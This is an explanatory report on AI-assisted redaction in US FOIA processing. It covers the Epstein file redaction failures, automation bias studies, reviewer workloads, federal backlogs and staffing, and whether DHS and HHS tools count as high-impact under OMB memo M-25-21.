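Within two days of the main release, victims' lawyers told a judge that they had found thousands of missing redactions. *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo, 2026) reports that the department withdrew several thousand documents and other files and blamed "technical or human error." Salon (2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal counted 43 exposed names, some of which appeared more than 100 times.

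Several of the mistakes were inconsistencies. Associated Press reporters found names that reviewers had redacted in one version of a file and left visible in another. In a set of more than 100 photographs of one young person, only the last showed her face. DW's *Epstein files* (2026) describes a transcript in which reviewers had removed a survivor's name everywhere except on the last page, where a lawyer thanked her. A computer can search a finished transcript for a name in a fraction of a second, so it could catch one that a reviewer, who may be tired by the last page, has missed.

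A search works only if the office knows what to search for. According to Michigan Public (2026), the department acknowledged that victims and their lawyers were still supplying new nicknames, email addresses and family names after the release. Even a careful reviewer could not have known from reading alone that an unfamiliar nickname belonged to a victim.

Other failures were technical. In some files, readers could copy the text from under a black box. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* suggests that officials drew boxes without using the tool that deletes the text. But one affected file was an exhibit from an earlier civil case, and the department says it kept redactions already in documents it had collected, so some of these boxes may have been defective for years. Either way, the release exposed the information even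 if the decision to redact it was right.

The department also hid too much. Under its protocol, reviewers were not supposed to redact Epstein's own email addresses, but the podcast host Katie Phang, who is suing over the redactions, found one blacked out. Reviewers also redacted the recipient of an email in which Epstein mentioned a "torture video." The recipient was an Emirati businessperson, according to members of Congress who read the original. Newsday's *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026) reports that the committee described both excessive and missing redactions, and presumed that speed had caused the missing ones.

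Some disputed redactions came from the reviewers' instructions. The department redacted or withheld about 200,000 pages citing legal privileges, which are not among the five permitted reasons its protocol quotes from the Act. If that was a mistake, a second reviewer following the same protocol would have repeated it. An office has to check its instructions separately, before hundreds of people or a program apply them.

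The department's error figures are hard to use. Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, said that the mistakes affected ".001 percent of all the materials." That would be 35 of the 3.5 million pages released, which is inconsistent with 43 exposed names, some repeated more than 100 times. In later testimony, reproduced in Grabien's *Blanche on Not Properly Redacting Victim’s Names in the Epstein Files*, Blanche said that about 1% of the redactions needed fixing after the release. This figure is more plausible, but it counts only mistakes that somebody noticed.

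Better evidence may come from outside the department. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2026) opened an audit in April, and a federal judge has been privately reading unredacted documents, according to FOX 13's *Judge reviewing whether DOJ over-redacted Epstein documents*. A useful audit would show how many of the exposed names the software had highlighted. The list or the software was at fault for any name that wasn't highlighted, while reviewers who overlooked highlighted names needed more time or a second reader.

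### Automation bias

A reviewer who starts from a page of proposed redactions also has to contend with automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when their own judgment or the evidence should lead them to reject it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias produces errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they overlook a problem the machine did not flag.

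Both errors could happen with the invented CBP email about Officer Ruiz. If the software marked the sentence that already appears on CBP's website and the reviewer accepted the redaction, that would be an error of commission. If the software misread the passport number in the scanned copy and the reviewer didn't notice that the number was unmarked, that would be an error of omission.

In the experiment most like redaction review, 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favorable view of AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Redaction software often makes corrections take extra effort, since reviewers can accept a suggested box with one click but must redraw it or type an explanation to change it.

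Experts also follow bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumor cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their answer. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers report the 38 wrong switches as an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the AI was right in some of the 560 assessments, so experts who received wrong advice must have followed it more than 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make wrong switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

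People can also trust software too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. A FOIA reviewer who rejected correct advice would remove proposed redactions that should have stayed. The experiment didn't measure errors of omission, which in redaction expose people's private information.

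It is uncertain how much of this applies to FOIA officers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had little knowledge of the task and no stake in it. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. This is encouraging for experienced officers with enough time, but less so for someone the agency has just moved from another job to clear 10,000 boxes.

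A person working with a program does not necessarily do better than either alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial of medical diagnosis in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements did better than conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged fluent answers from GPT-4, an older language model, that were usually but not always right. It concludes that giving people meaningful help with this task is difficult.

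According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. A reviewer can easily check "This number matches the passport format," but not "Release would discourage frank discussion." The software should therefore point the reviewer to facts, such as the date of the agency's decision or the page on its website where the sentence already appears.

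### Why a wrong box is easier to catch than a missed name

The imaginary tool from the previous section marks 180 of 1,000 passages for redaction, including 85 that it should have left unmarked, and misses 5 that it should have marked. A reviewer who looks only at the marked passages can find all 85 unnecessary redactions but none of the 5 misses, which are among the 820 unmarked passages, or one in every 164.

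After release, however, missed redactions are easier to spot than unnecessary ones. Anyone who opens the file can read an exposed name, but ordinary FOIA requesters never get to read the originals, so they can't tell whether the text under a black box is exempt. In the Epstein release, victims' lawyers documented exposed names within two days. Parkinson and O'Brien (2026) report in *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names* that the hidden names of men came to light more than a week after the release, when members of Congress read the originals.

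An agency that learns about its mistakes only from complaints will mostly hear about redacting too little. If it adjusts its software in response, it will withhold more and more.

### Why reviewers leave boxes in place

A reviewer who wrongly removes a proposed redaction can cause a scandal, whereas wrongly keeping one leads, at worst, to an appeal months later, which a colleague will probably handle.

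If a reviewer expects 20 times as much blame for a leak as for an unnecessary redaction, keeping a proposed redaction is safer for the reviewer whenever the chance that the text is exempt exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. At five times the blame, the threshold is 1 in 6, or about 17%. A reviewer who follows these incentives will withhold a great deal that the law requires the agency to release.

The Justice Department told Congress that its Epstein reviewers had devoted virtually all their attention to protecting victims. That priority was right for files about sexual abuse, but if a manager sets the same one for an agency's budget emails, reviewers will redact too much.

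Pressure from superiors can make staff checks less reliable. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Is Dismantling FOIA* reports that at least three employees of CBP's FOIA office, including the director, were fired after one of them objected to mislabeling. The same office is to check the redactions that Google's tools propose. Its reviewers need to know that they can reject a proposed redaction without risking their jobs, especially if the passage embarrasses the agency.

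### How long a proper review takes

According to HHS's figures for its pilot, the software took just over 8 hours to propose 148,813 redactions in a 13,089-page test. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each would need about 207 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, to check them all. About 26 reviewers would have to work at once to keep up with the software.

A reviewer can confirm a Social Security number in five seconds, but finding out whether an official had already made a decision takes longer. If 90% of the boxes took three seconds each and the rest took a minute each, checking them all would take about 360 hours.

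This doesn't include time to look for missed passages. Reading the same 13,089 pages at a minute each would take 218 hours. The pages average 11 boxes each, so a reviewer who spent five seconds on each box would use nearly the whole minute. Allowing a minute for the text and five seconds for each box brings the total to 425 hours.

Reading the 44,811 pages from HHS's other test at a minute a page would take about 747 hours, or almost 19 working weeks.

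Grouping identical items can greatly reduce the work. If each passport number or name appeared five times on average, reviewers of the first batch would face about 30,000 decisions instead of 148,813, and would need 41 hours at five seconds per decision. The instructions for the Epstein review also allowed batch redactions. This method, like automatic copying, works much better for identifying numbers than for internal advice.

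HHS states that analysts review and approve all the software's suggestions, but it also refers to "the pages manually reviewed," which implies that people did not read every page. Both can be true if analysts looked at every suggested redaction but read only some pages in full. An overseer should ask HHS which pages analysts read in full and how long they spent on each redaction. If eight people approved all 148,813 redactions in one eight-hour day, they spent about a second and a half on each, which is too little time for a review.

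### Ways to organize the review

The table compares six designs for the batch of 13,089 pages. The hours are based on assumed times of one minute to read a page, five seconds to check a box and 20 seconds to write a reason. They are only as accurate as those assumptions, so an office should use its own times instead.

| Design | What it catches | What it doesn't catch | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
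| Read every page and check every box | Unnecessary redactions and missed passages | Whatever a tired reader overlooks | 425 |
| Check only the marked passages | Unnecessary redactions | Missed passages | 207 |
| Read a random sample of 300 pages | Frequent mistakes of both kinds | Most individual mistakes | 10 |
| Blind second review of a tenth of the pages | Both kinds of mistake on those pages | Mistakes on the other pages | 22, plus time to settle disagreements |
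| Written reason for every accepted or rejected box | Boxes that reviewers accept out of habit | Missed passages | 827 on top of checking |
| Planted errors | Inattentive reviewers | Mistakes in the real proposals | Under 1, plus preparation |

Checking only the marked passages is the quickest way to review every proposal, and an office under pressure will be tempted to check nothing else. This is reasonable for records with few personal details, or when a separate test has shown that the tool rarely misses anything in similar files, but it is a poor choice for witness statements or medical files.

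An office can use a sample to judge whether a batch is good enough to release, but sampling doesn't remove errors from the pages nobody checked. If 1% of the pages expose a name, a sample of 300 will turn up about three of them and leave about 128 in the release. The office therefore has to correct the rule that failed and search the rest of the batch for the same mistake. Alexander Howard, a former member of the FOIA Advisory Committee, proposes in *AI and FOIA* that agencies publish "risk-limiting audits" of AI tools whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Election officials use this type of audit, checking randomly chosen ballots until the evidence for the result is strong enough. A FOIA office could likewise set the highest error rate it will tolerate and keep reading pages until it can rule out a higher one.

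The sample should include documents that staff set aside, because a FOIA office that checks only its redactions would miss them. In the Epstein review, a reviewer who tagged a document "non-responsive" or "duplicate" moved on without redacting anything. Rye's *The Justice Department Wrote Down How to Make the Epstein Files Disappear* (2026) points out that such a document never needed the written justification that the Act requires for every redaction. The protocol even told reviewers to treat victims' school records as non-responsive. Rye accepts that protecting those records was right but objects that this method left no public trace.

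In a blind second review, another person marks a clean copy, as in an accuracy test. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. But the pathology experts also decided first, and some still changed correct answers after seeing the AI's. The office should therefore save the second reviewer's marks before showing that reviewer the other marks.

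A blind review also lets an office estimate how many exempt passages everyone missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 90 exempt passages and the other finds 80, with 75 on both lists, so together they have found 95. The second reviewer caught 75 of the first one's 90, or five-sixths, so that reviewer's 80 passages are probably about five-sixths of the total, which would be 96. That leaves about one passage undiscovered. The true number could be higher, because both reviewers are likely to overlook the same difficult passages.

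If reviewers have to give a reason only when they reject a box, accepting it is easier, and the 2,784-person experiment suggests that people will choose the easier option. Requiring a reason for both decisions removes that bias but takes 827 hours, more than everything else in the table. An office could instead require reasons only where the exemption depends on judgment. If that applied to a tenth of the boxes, the time would fall to 83 hours, and the office would have a record of the harm it expected from each disclosure. The reviewer has to write the reason, because one filled in by the software would be another proposal for the reviewer to accept.

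To plant errors, an office adds some unjustified redaction boxes to a batch and removes some justified ones, without telling the reviewers where. Airport security tests its screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 removed boxes and also find 30 passages that the software missed, the software probably missed about 50 passages in total, and about 20 are still there. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The office must correct every planted error before release.

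For a batch like HHS's, it would be sensible for the office to check every box, require reasons for the tenth of boxes that depend on judgment, and do a blind review of a tenth of the pages. This would take about 310 hours, roughly a quarter less than reading everything. When the office searches the finished files for redacted names, it should include nicknames and misspellings. If an exposed name could endanger someone, the office should also read every page, even if that uses up the time the software saved.

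## How much waiting time the tools can save

Agencies justify redaction software mainly by speed. Even if the software saves more time than staff spend checking its recommendations, requesters may not get their records much sooner. That depends on how much of the wait comes from reviewing records.

### Requests, backlog and staff

Federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in the fiscal year ending in September 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). The backlog, which counts only requests past the legal deadline, also reached a record.

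| | Fiscal 2015 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 713,168 | 1,501,432 | 1,707,197 |
| Requests processed | 769,903 | 1,499,265 | 1,635,055 |
| Backlog at end of year | 102,828 | 267,056 | 339,671 |
| Full-time FOIA staff | 4,122 | 5,628 | 4,823 |
| Requests processed per employee | 187 | 266 | 339 |
| Average days for a simple request | 23 | 44 | 49 |

Agencies would have had to process only 4.4% more requests in fiscal 2025 to keep up with new ones. Even if software helped them do that, the backlog could still grow. In fiscal 2024 agencies processed almost as many requests as they received, but the backlog grew by about 66,000, presumably because older requests passed the deadline while staff closed newer ones.

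The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) receives 60% of all federal requests. It began fiscal 2025 with 221,068 pending requests, processed about a million and ended with 245,572, according to FedScoop. Of the requests still pending, 168,505 were overdue.

More than 600 government information specialists, the job category for FOIA professionals, have left their agencies since the second Trump administration began, including nearly 100 from DHS, according to FedScoop. The Justice Department's staff count fell by more, about 805, because it also includes the time of employees who work on FOIA part-time.

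OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) compares staff and backlogs at 25 large agencies. These are some of the most telling results:

| Agency | Change in FOIA staff | Change in backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −54% | +84% |
| Treasury | −39% | No real change |
| Veterans Affairs | −36% | +131% |
| DHS | −30% | +19% |
| Defense | −1% | +42% |
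| Small Business Administration | +51% | −73% |
| All 25 agencies | −16% | +27% |

Staff losses contribute to FOIA backlogs but don't fully explain them. Treasury lost more than a third of its FOIA staff without its backlog growing, while Defense kept nearly all of its staff and its backlog grew much larger.

The number of requests an agency processes is a poor measure of success. *A tale of two agencies* (Blutstein, 2026) reports that the Department of Education processed 3,916 requests in fiscal 2025, up from 3,119, despite losing more than half its staff. But requesters had withdrawn 1,508 of them, or 39%, compared with less than 2% across the government. Simple requests to the department took 171 days on average, according to Adam Marshall's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. If the department judged a new tool by the number of requests closed, it could report an improvement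 even if fewer people received records.

### What FOIA staff find slow

The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) describes a survey of 193 people who worked on federal FOIA requests or had done so in the previous three years. They responded between January and March 2026, and 67% were moderately or extremely concerned about the volume of requests.

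The survey's respondents most often said the hardest requests to handle were those for particular kinds of records, above all emails, but also videos, text messages and team chats. Vague or overbroad requests came next, followed by very large ones. One respondent wrote that staff can find electronic records quickly but can't review and release them quickly. Route Fifty's *How public records requests could help ‘fight AI with AI’* (2026) also names manual review as one of the biggest obstacles to a timely response.

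These answers support the case for software that speeds up review. Better technology was also the most common answer when the survey asked for solutions, ahead of changing the law, training requesters, raising fees and hiring staff. Although the question didn't mention AI, respondents said they wanted it to help with review and redaction. The subcommittee doesn't say how many did.

A redaction tool wouldn't fix several of the problems respondents described. It can't clarify a request for "any and all" records on a subject, or answer one that consists of the single word "hello." One respondent's agency had received no requests since February 2025, when it laid off the team that took them in. The most common strategy that worked was talking to requesters about what they needed. A narrower request saves time on both the search and the review, and leaves fewer proposed redactions to check.

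The committee also held 12 focus groups with 52 FOIA professionals. Participants wanted AI-assisted redaction. They often left the set questions to trade advice on how to buy good software, and a slow purchase would delay any time savings.

The FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) says that "FOIA professionals are drowning." It describes AI as a potential boon for processing requests, but none of its 11 recommendations tells agencies to adopt AI redaction. It recommends that Congress fund FOIA offices adequately and that agencies match staff and technology to their workload, and it suggests that the next committee evaluate AI. This caution is justified because the survey and focus groups recorded what staff want, not how much time any tool saved. The report gives the backlog as more than 267,000 requests, which is the fiscal 2024 figure. The committee approved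 the report on July 16, 2026, according to the National Archives' *2024-2026 FOIA Advisory Committee Approves Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), about two weeks after the Justice Department published the higher number.

### How faster review affects the whole request

Suppose a request takes 40 working days. It waits 10 days before anyone starts on it, the search takes 8, review takes 15, and another office's comments and final approval take 7. A tool that cuts review time by 60% would reduce review to 6 days, and the requester would get the records after 31 days, a saving of 22.5%. Even if review took no time, the request would take 25 days.

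The percentage saving for any request is review's share of the total time multiplied by the share of review time that the tool saves. The table shows the savings for other 40-day requests, again with a tool that cuts review time by 60%.

| Days spent on review | Share of total time | New total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 37.6 days | 6% |
| 10 | 25% | 34 days | 15% |
| 15 | 37.5% | 31 days | 22.5% |
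| 24 | 60% | 25.6 days | 36% |
| 32 | 80% | 20.8 days | 48% |

A tool that cuts review time by 60% would bring a 40-day request within the usual 20-day deadline only if review took more than 33 of the 40 days. The 60% must also include the time staff spend checking the tool's proposed redactions.

The Justice Department's summary gives total processing times but not the time for each stage, so an office has to work out for itself what share of the time goes to review. Its tracking system may already show when each request arrived, when the search produced the records, when review began and ended, and when the office sent the records out. The office should calculate the share separately for different kinds of request, because a request for thousands of emails may spend most of its time in review, while a request for one short report may spend almost none.

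Redaction tools could help with only about half of all requests. In fiscal 2025, agencies closed 49.6% of requests for procedural or administrative reasons, including 30% for which they found no records. They withheld something in about 41% of requests and released everything in nearly 10%, but staff still had to read the records released in full. The requests that need review probably take up much more than half of the staff's time, but a time saving measured on large email requests will not apply to the average requester.

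The exemptions that agencies cite most are easier for software to handle. The two privacy exemptions, 6 and 7(C), made up 61% of all exemption citations, and Exemption 7(E), for law enforcement techniques, made up another 23%. Exemption 5, where the tested software makes many mistakes, accounted for only 6%. However, these are shares of citations rather than working time, and decisions under Exemption 5 tend to take longer.

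The 40-day example may understate the benefit, because if requests are waiting for busy reviewers, faster review also shortens the wait before anyone starts. Suppose review takes 37.5% of the staff's hours, the same as its share of the days in the example. Cutting review time by 60% then reduces the hours per request by 22.5%, so the same staff can process 29% more requests. But faster review does little for the queue if the delay is in the search or in getting another agency's comments.

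If a reviewer saves time by accepting unnecessary redactions, a colleague may later have to spend that time on an appeal. Appeals take 94 days on average, so a requester who needs the missing text waits much longer than 40 days. Agencies received 32,059 appeals in fiscal 2025, 59% more than the year before, and the backlog of appeals more than doubled to 11,652, though nothing connects this increase to AI.

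### Requests written with AI

AI also makes requests easier to write. David Cuillier estimated that at least 29% of the requests the Department of Education received in July 2026 were written at least partly by AI, compared with almost none before 2025. MIT Technology Review published the estimate on November 25, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026).

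If 29% of requests were written with AI, AI could have increased the department's requests by anywhere from 0%, if everyone who used it would have written a request anyway, to about 41%, if none of them would have. The upper figure is 41% because 29 of every 100 requests would be additional to the other 71. The 29% estimate also covers just one month at one department, which receives only about 5,000 requests a year.

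The committee's survey suggests a smaller share, but it is weaker evidence. Of the respondents, 46% said they had received AI-generated requests, and half didn't know whether they had. Of those who said they had, 58% thought AI wrote no more than a tenth of the requests they received. They identified such requests by odd or repetitive language, almost-correct legal citations, and speed, with one respondent reporting 100 requests within seconds. Respondents relying on these signs would miss a well-written request that someone had drafted with AI and sent on its own. They can also mistake other requests for AI-generated ones, since people have used letter generators and automated scripts to file requests for years, as the FOIA Advisory Committee points out.

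Companies send far more requests. SmartProcure and Pursuit, which collect government records for businesses, each send about 180,000 requests a year, and a third company, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 a day. At that pace, it would send more in a year than all federal agencies received in fiscal 2025. Most of these companies' requests must be going to state and local offices, because the companies collect records from thousands of agencies and FOIA covers only 117.

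Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026) reports that Chautauqua County, New York, sought another paralegal for its law department at a cost of $105,982. The county blamed AI for the increase in work from requests under FOIL, the state's freedom of information law.

Growth in requests can quickly use up the time that software saves. Federal requests rose by 13.7% in fiscal 2025. Two more years at that rate would increase them by 29%, matching the increase in what staff can process with the tool in the example. Requesters would then wait about as long as they did before the tool, though they would wait even longer without it.

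Some survey respondents wanted to ban AI-generated requests or make requesters prove that they are human. A test such as a captcha could stop large numbers of automated requests, but a ban would also block someone who used a chatbot to write one reasonable request. Transparency advocates worry that new limits will burden journalists, researchers and immigration lawyers, Newsroom America reports. Respondents also suggested grouping near-identical requests, which would save work without excluding anyone.

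### Whether software can make up for lost staff

There is a strong case that agencies can't keep up without automation. Since fiscal 2015, requests have grown by 139% and FOIA staff by only 17%. Marshall argues that the government would be falling behind even if its FOIA resources had stayed the same. Agencies received about 208,000 more requests in fiscal 2025 than they processed in fiscal 2024, which supports his argument. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Artificial intelligence and the new era of government transparency*, goes further and describes AI as powerful enough to search records, redact them and answer requesters.

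But the staff cuts made the shortage much worse. Each remaining employee processed 27% more requests in fiscal 2025 than in the previous year. If all 5,628 employees had stayed and worked at that pace, agencies would have processed about 200,000 more requests than they received. Staff might not have kept up that pace, since some survey respondents reported working beyond their paid hours and one took leave to catch up on cases. Contractors, who may not be included in the staff count, could also have done some of the work.

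Under the earlier calculation, software that cuts review time by 60% would offset Education's loss of 54% of its staff only if review made up about 90% of the office's work. Review would have to make up about 51% of the work at DHS, which lost 30% of its staff, and about 27% across the 25 agencies, a share that is plausible for many offices. These figures assume that the number of requests stays the same and that the tool works equally well on all records. Software could therefore compensate for modest losses, but it is very unlikely to replace half the staff of an office that also has to log requests, search for records, talk to requesters and answer appeals.

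Losing staff also makes the software harder to use safely. Abigail Kunkler told FedScoop that "gutted" FOIA offices have limited ability to check an AI's work carefully while managers press them to be efficient. Route Fifty reports that the National Archives has warned that AI is no substitute for a FOIA professional's judgment on exemptions and foreseeable harm. The offices with the longest queues have the most to gain from faster review, but they may also have the fewest experienced staff to catch the tool's mistakes.

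Old technology and poorly organized records cause delays too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tackling the Root Causes of Delays for Government Information*, Michele Kimball traces the backlog to internal systems that can't manage the requests agencies receive. Howard thinks AI could speed up responses if agencies had spent the past decade cleaning and structuring their records, but they have not. An office whose emails are scattered across several systems may gain more from fixing its search than from buying a redaction tool.

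Agencies can also reduce the number of requests. The law already requires them to post records that people have requested three or more times, and Margaret Kwoka, a law professor at Ohio State, argues for posting commonly requested information before anyone asks. The FOIA Advisory Committee has made six recommendations for giving people easier access to their own records outside FOIA. Such access could remove the wait for a FOIA officer for a traveler who only wants their own file.

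## How agencies approve and oversee the tools

Someone in the agency has to approve the tool before staff see its proposed redactions. The main rules are in a 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which officials usually call M-25-21. In it, OMB told agencies to adopt AI faster but to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses. Each agency must have a chief AI officer, who oversees decisions about which uses are high-impact.

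### What counts as high-impact AI

AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, employment and similar programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
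- strategic assets, including information marked as sensitive or classified

The wording "a principal basis" means a decision can have more than one, so an AI tool could qualify even if an employee's judgment also contributed.

OMB lists 15 categories of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition of high-impact must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. FOIA processing is not on the list, but an agency can classify it as high-impact under the general definition.

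A high-impact use must meet seven minimum practices. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document them, and must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific system if following it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must put the reasons in writing, renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days.

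Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it. People who interact with the AI must be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

Robles reported that HHS was still testing its system at the end of November 2026. If HHS considers the system high-impact, the exemption could cover a trial in one office, but probably not use across all six centers that HHS plans to merge. The same goes for a CBP tool meant to handle 100,000 or more requests or documents.

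The definition seems not to have changed since 2025. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, quoted it in August 2026 and treated M-25-21 as the controlling policy. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added rules for buying language models. Those rules expire after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

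### Applying the test to redaction

M-25-21 doesn't cover some redaction software, because OMB doesn't count a program as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. A tool that searches for passport numbers by pattern is therefore exempt. The memo does cover trained models, including language models.

If the tool fails to redact a name, it affects somebody's privacy, which the definition explicitly lists as an interest. An unnecessary redaction may not affect a listed interest. The requester loses text that the law entitles them to, but DHS could argue that access to a record is neither a civil right nor a critical government resource. This argument is weak if the requester needs their own immigration file to fight deportation, and stronger if the requester is a company collecting contract prices. Since the same tool can make both kinds of mistake, its effect on privacy is probably enough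 to satisfy this part of the test.

The dispute is therefore mostly about the phrase "principal basis." The most detailed official advice on it is OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). This guidance concerns hiring and is not an official OMB determination, but OPM consulted OMB, and the guidance's reasoning applies easily to FOIA.

According to OPM, whether a tool is high-impact depends on whose judgment justifies the decision, so human oversight alone doesn't take it out of that category. The AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record and reaches a conclusion from it. It is a principal basis if officials in practice "ratify AI outputs without independent review", regardless of the formal procedure, or if an official's reason for an adverse recommendation only restates the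 AI's.

In the invented email about Officer Ruiz, the FOIA officer can justify the "(b)(5)" box on the recommendation by asking whether the supervisor had made a decision and recording the answer and the expected harm. If the FOIA officer just reads the tool's explanation that release would discourage frank discussion and clicks "accept," the only justification is the one the tool generated.

The table applies OPM's reasoning to several ways of working.

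| How staff use the tool | Is its output a principal basis? |
|---|---|
| Read the whole page, check the facts and write their own reasons | Probably not |
| Check every box but don't read the unmarked text | Probably yes for what they release, since only the software looked for exempt passages there |
| Accept boxes without checking the facts, or keep the tool's reasons | Yes |
| Let the software tag records as irrelevant and don't reread them | Yes |

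Similarly, OPM holds that when software flags no problems in a hiring file, that result can't replace an official's required certification.

This makes it hard for an agency to get both the lighter label, "not high-impact," and the full time savings. By the earlier estimate, reading every page and checking every box in HHS's 13,089-page test would take 425 hours, while checking only the boxes would take 207. The slower review supports the lighter label much better.

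### The DHS label

DHS has given its FOIA redaction tool that label, according to FedScoop. The argument is that the software only makes suggestions and an employee decides. OMB accepts that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the outcome. Other agencies seem to see redaction the same way. The FBI's redaction tools, for example, are among its low-impact uses, according to FEDagent.

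The argument against the label is that a proposed redaction shapes the decision by directing the reviewer's attention, and that automation bias makes the reviewer more likely to accept a wrong one. In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, says that agencies often treat a tool as lower-risk if it doesn't make the decision directly. Anex-Ries objects that such a tool can still have "a really significant impact on an outcome."

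DHS used this reasoning in an earlier inventory, where it classed some tools as not affecting people's rights because a human reviewed the output. Just Security criticized this because people tend to defer to automated outputs and the information could still end up in an investigation or prosecution.

The critics have the better argument until DHS shows how its reviewers will work. The label could be right if the reviewers read the records independently, but DHS has published no procedure for this. In the summer of 2026 the tool was also still in pre-deployment, which DHS AI Explorer's *Glossary* defines as "under development or testing, not yet in operational use." DHS could have called it high-impact at that stage without interrupting any work, then reconsidered once it had evidence from real reviews.

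With a high-impact label, DHS would have to do the following:

| Minimum practice | What it would involve for redaction |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test the tool in conditions that reflect real use, and plan how to reduce its risks |
| Impact assessment | Compare the expected benefits with the present process; document the data, privacy effects and costs; get an independent review and a signature accepting the risk |
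| Monitoring | Repeat the tests and look for harm, including after a change in the software or the records |
| Training | Train and assess FOIA staff on this particular tool |
| Human oversight | Make someone accountable and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Offer people affected a timely human review, where appropriate |
| Feedback | Let staff and the public comment, where appropriate |

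The first two would change the most. DHS already has an appeals process for requesters, and OMB would let DHS adapt it, but a person whose name the agency exposed can't use it. A new label would not guarantee that the tool is accurate, because OMB sets no minimum recall or precision, the independent reviewer works for the same agency, and the agency doesn't have to publish the assessment.

Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union doubts that the tools will be tested properly. The Biden and Trump administrations both wrote policies for testing government AI, but Venzke sees little progress under either. Venzke told FedScoop that AI might help agencies find documents, but that redaction is a legal question AI isn't ready to decide.

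FedScoop's article contains no DHS reply to this criticism. The closest thing to a reply is DHS's statement in its annual report that it expects more automation to "improve efficiency and reduce administrative redundancies."

### How reliable the DHS inventory is

Venzke's doubt is more convincing in light of how DHS has handled the tools that it does consider high-impact. DHS has more than 50 of them, and didn't publish its updated account of their safeguards until July 2026, more than three months after OMB's deadline, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Some of the changes made the inventory less informative:

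- CBP downgraded an identity tool for travelers from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not." It gave no reason and deleted what it had written about risk management.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a license plate tool back to the pilot stage, although DHS said it had been operational since September 2025. The agency removed the information on safeguards there too.

DHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions about the update. Its revisions don't all go in one direction, since it also moved one airport screening tool up to high-impact and described the tool's safeguards. But an overseer can't assume that someone has checked a label. In February 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that DHS didn't verify whether it had described each use correctly (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

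DHS lists RelativityOne, CBP's document review platform, as a knowledge retrieval system. But according to the 2024 privacy document, the software "can independently make such binary coding decisions" about whether a record is relevant. Patrick Eddington told FedScoop that this capability, which the listing omits, is the one most likely to trigger a high-impact review. The listing also doesn't show whether DHS considers the tool high-impact or what safeguards it uses.

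Eddington is right that this function needs its own entry. OMB's definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, and its examples are word processors and map navigation. Software that can determine whether a requester ever sees a record is quite different. OMB's discussion of AI risk also covers decisions that nobody notices, such as when software "silently declines to take an action." The tool may still not be high-impact if CBP staff reread the records it tags as irrelevant, and CBP could settle the question by publishing that procedure.

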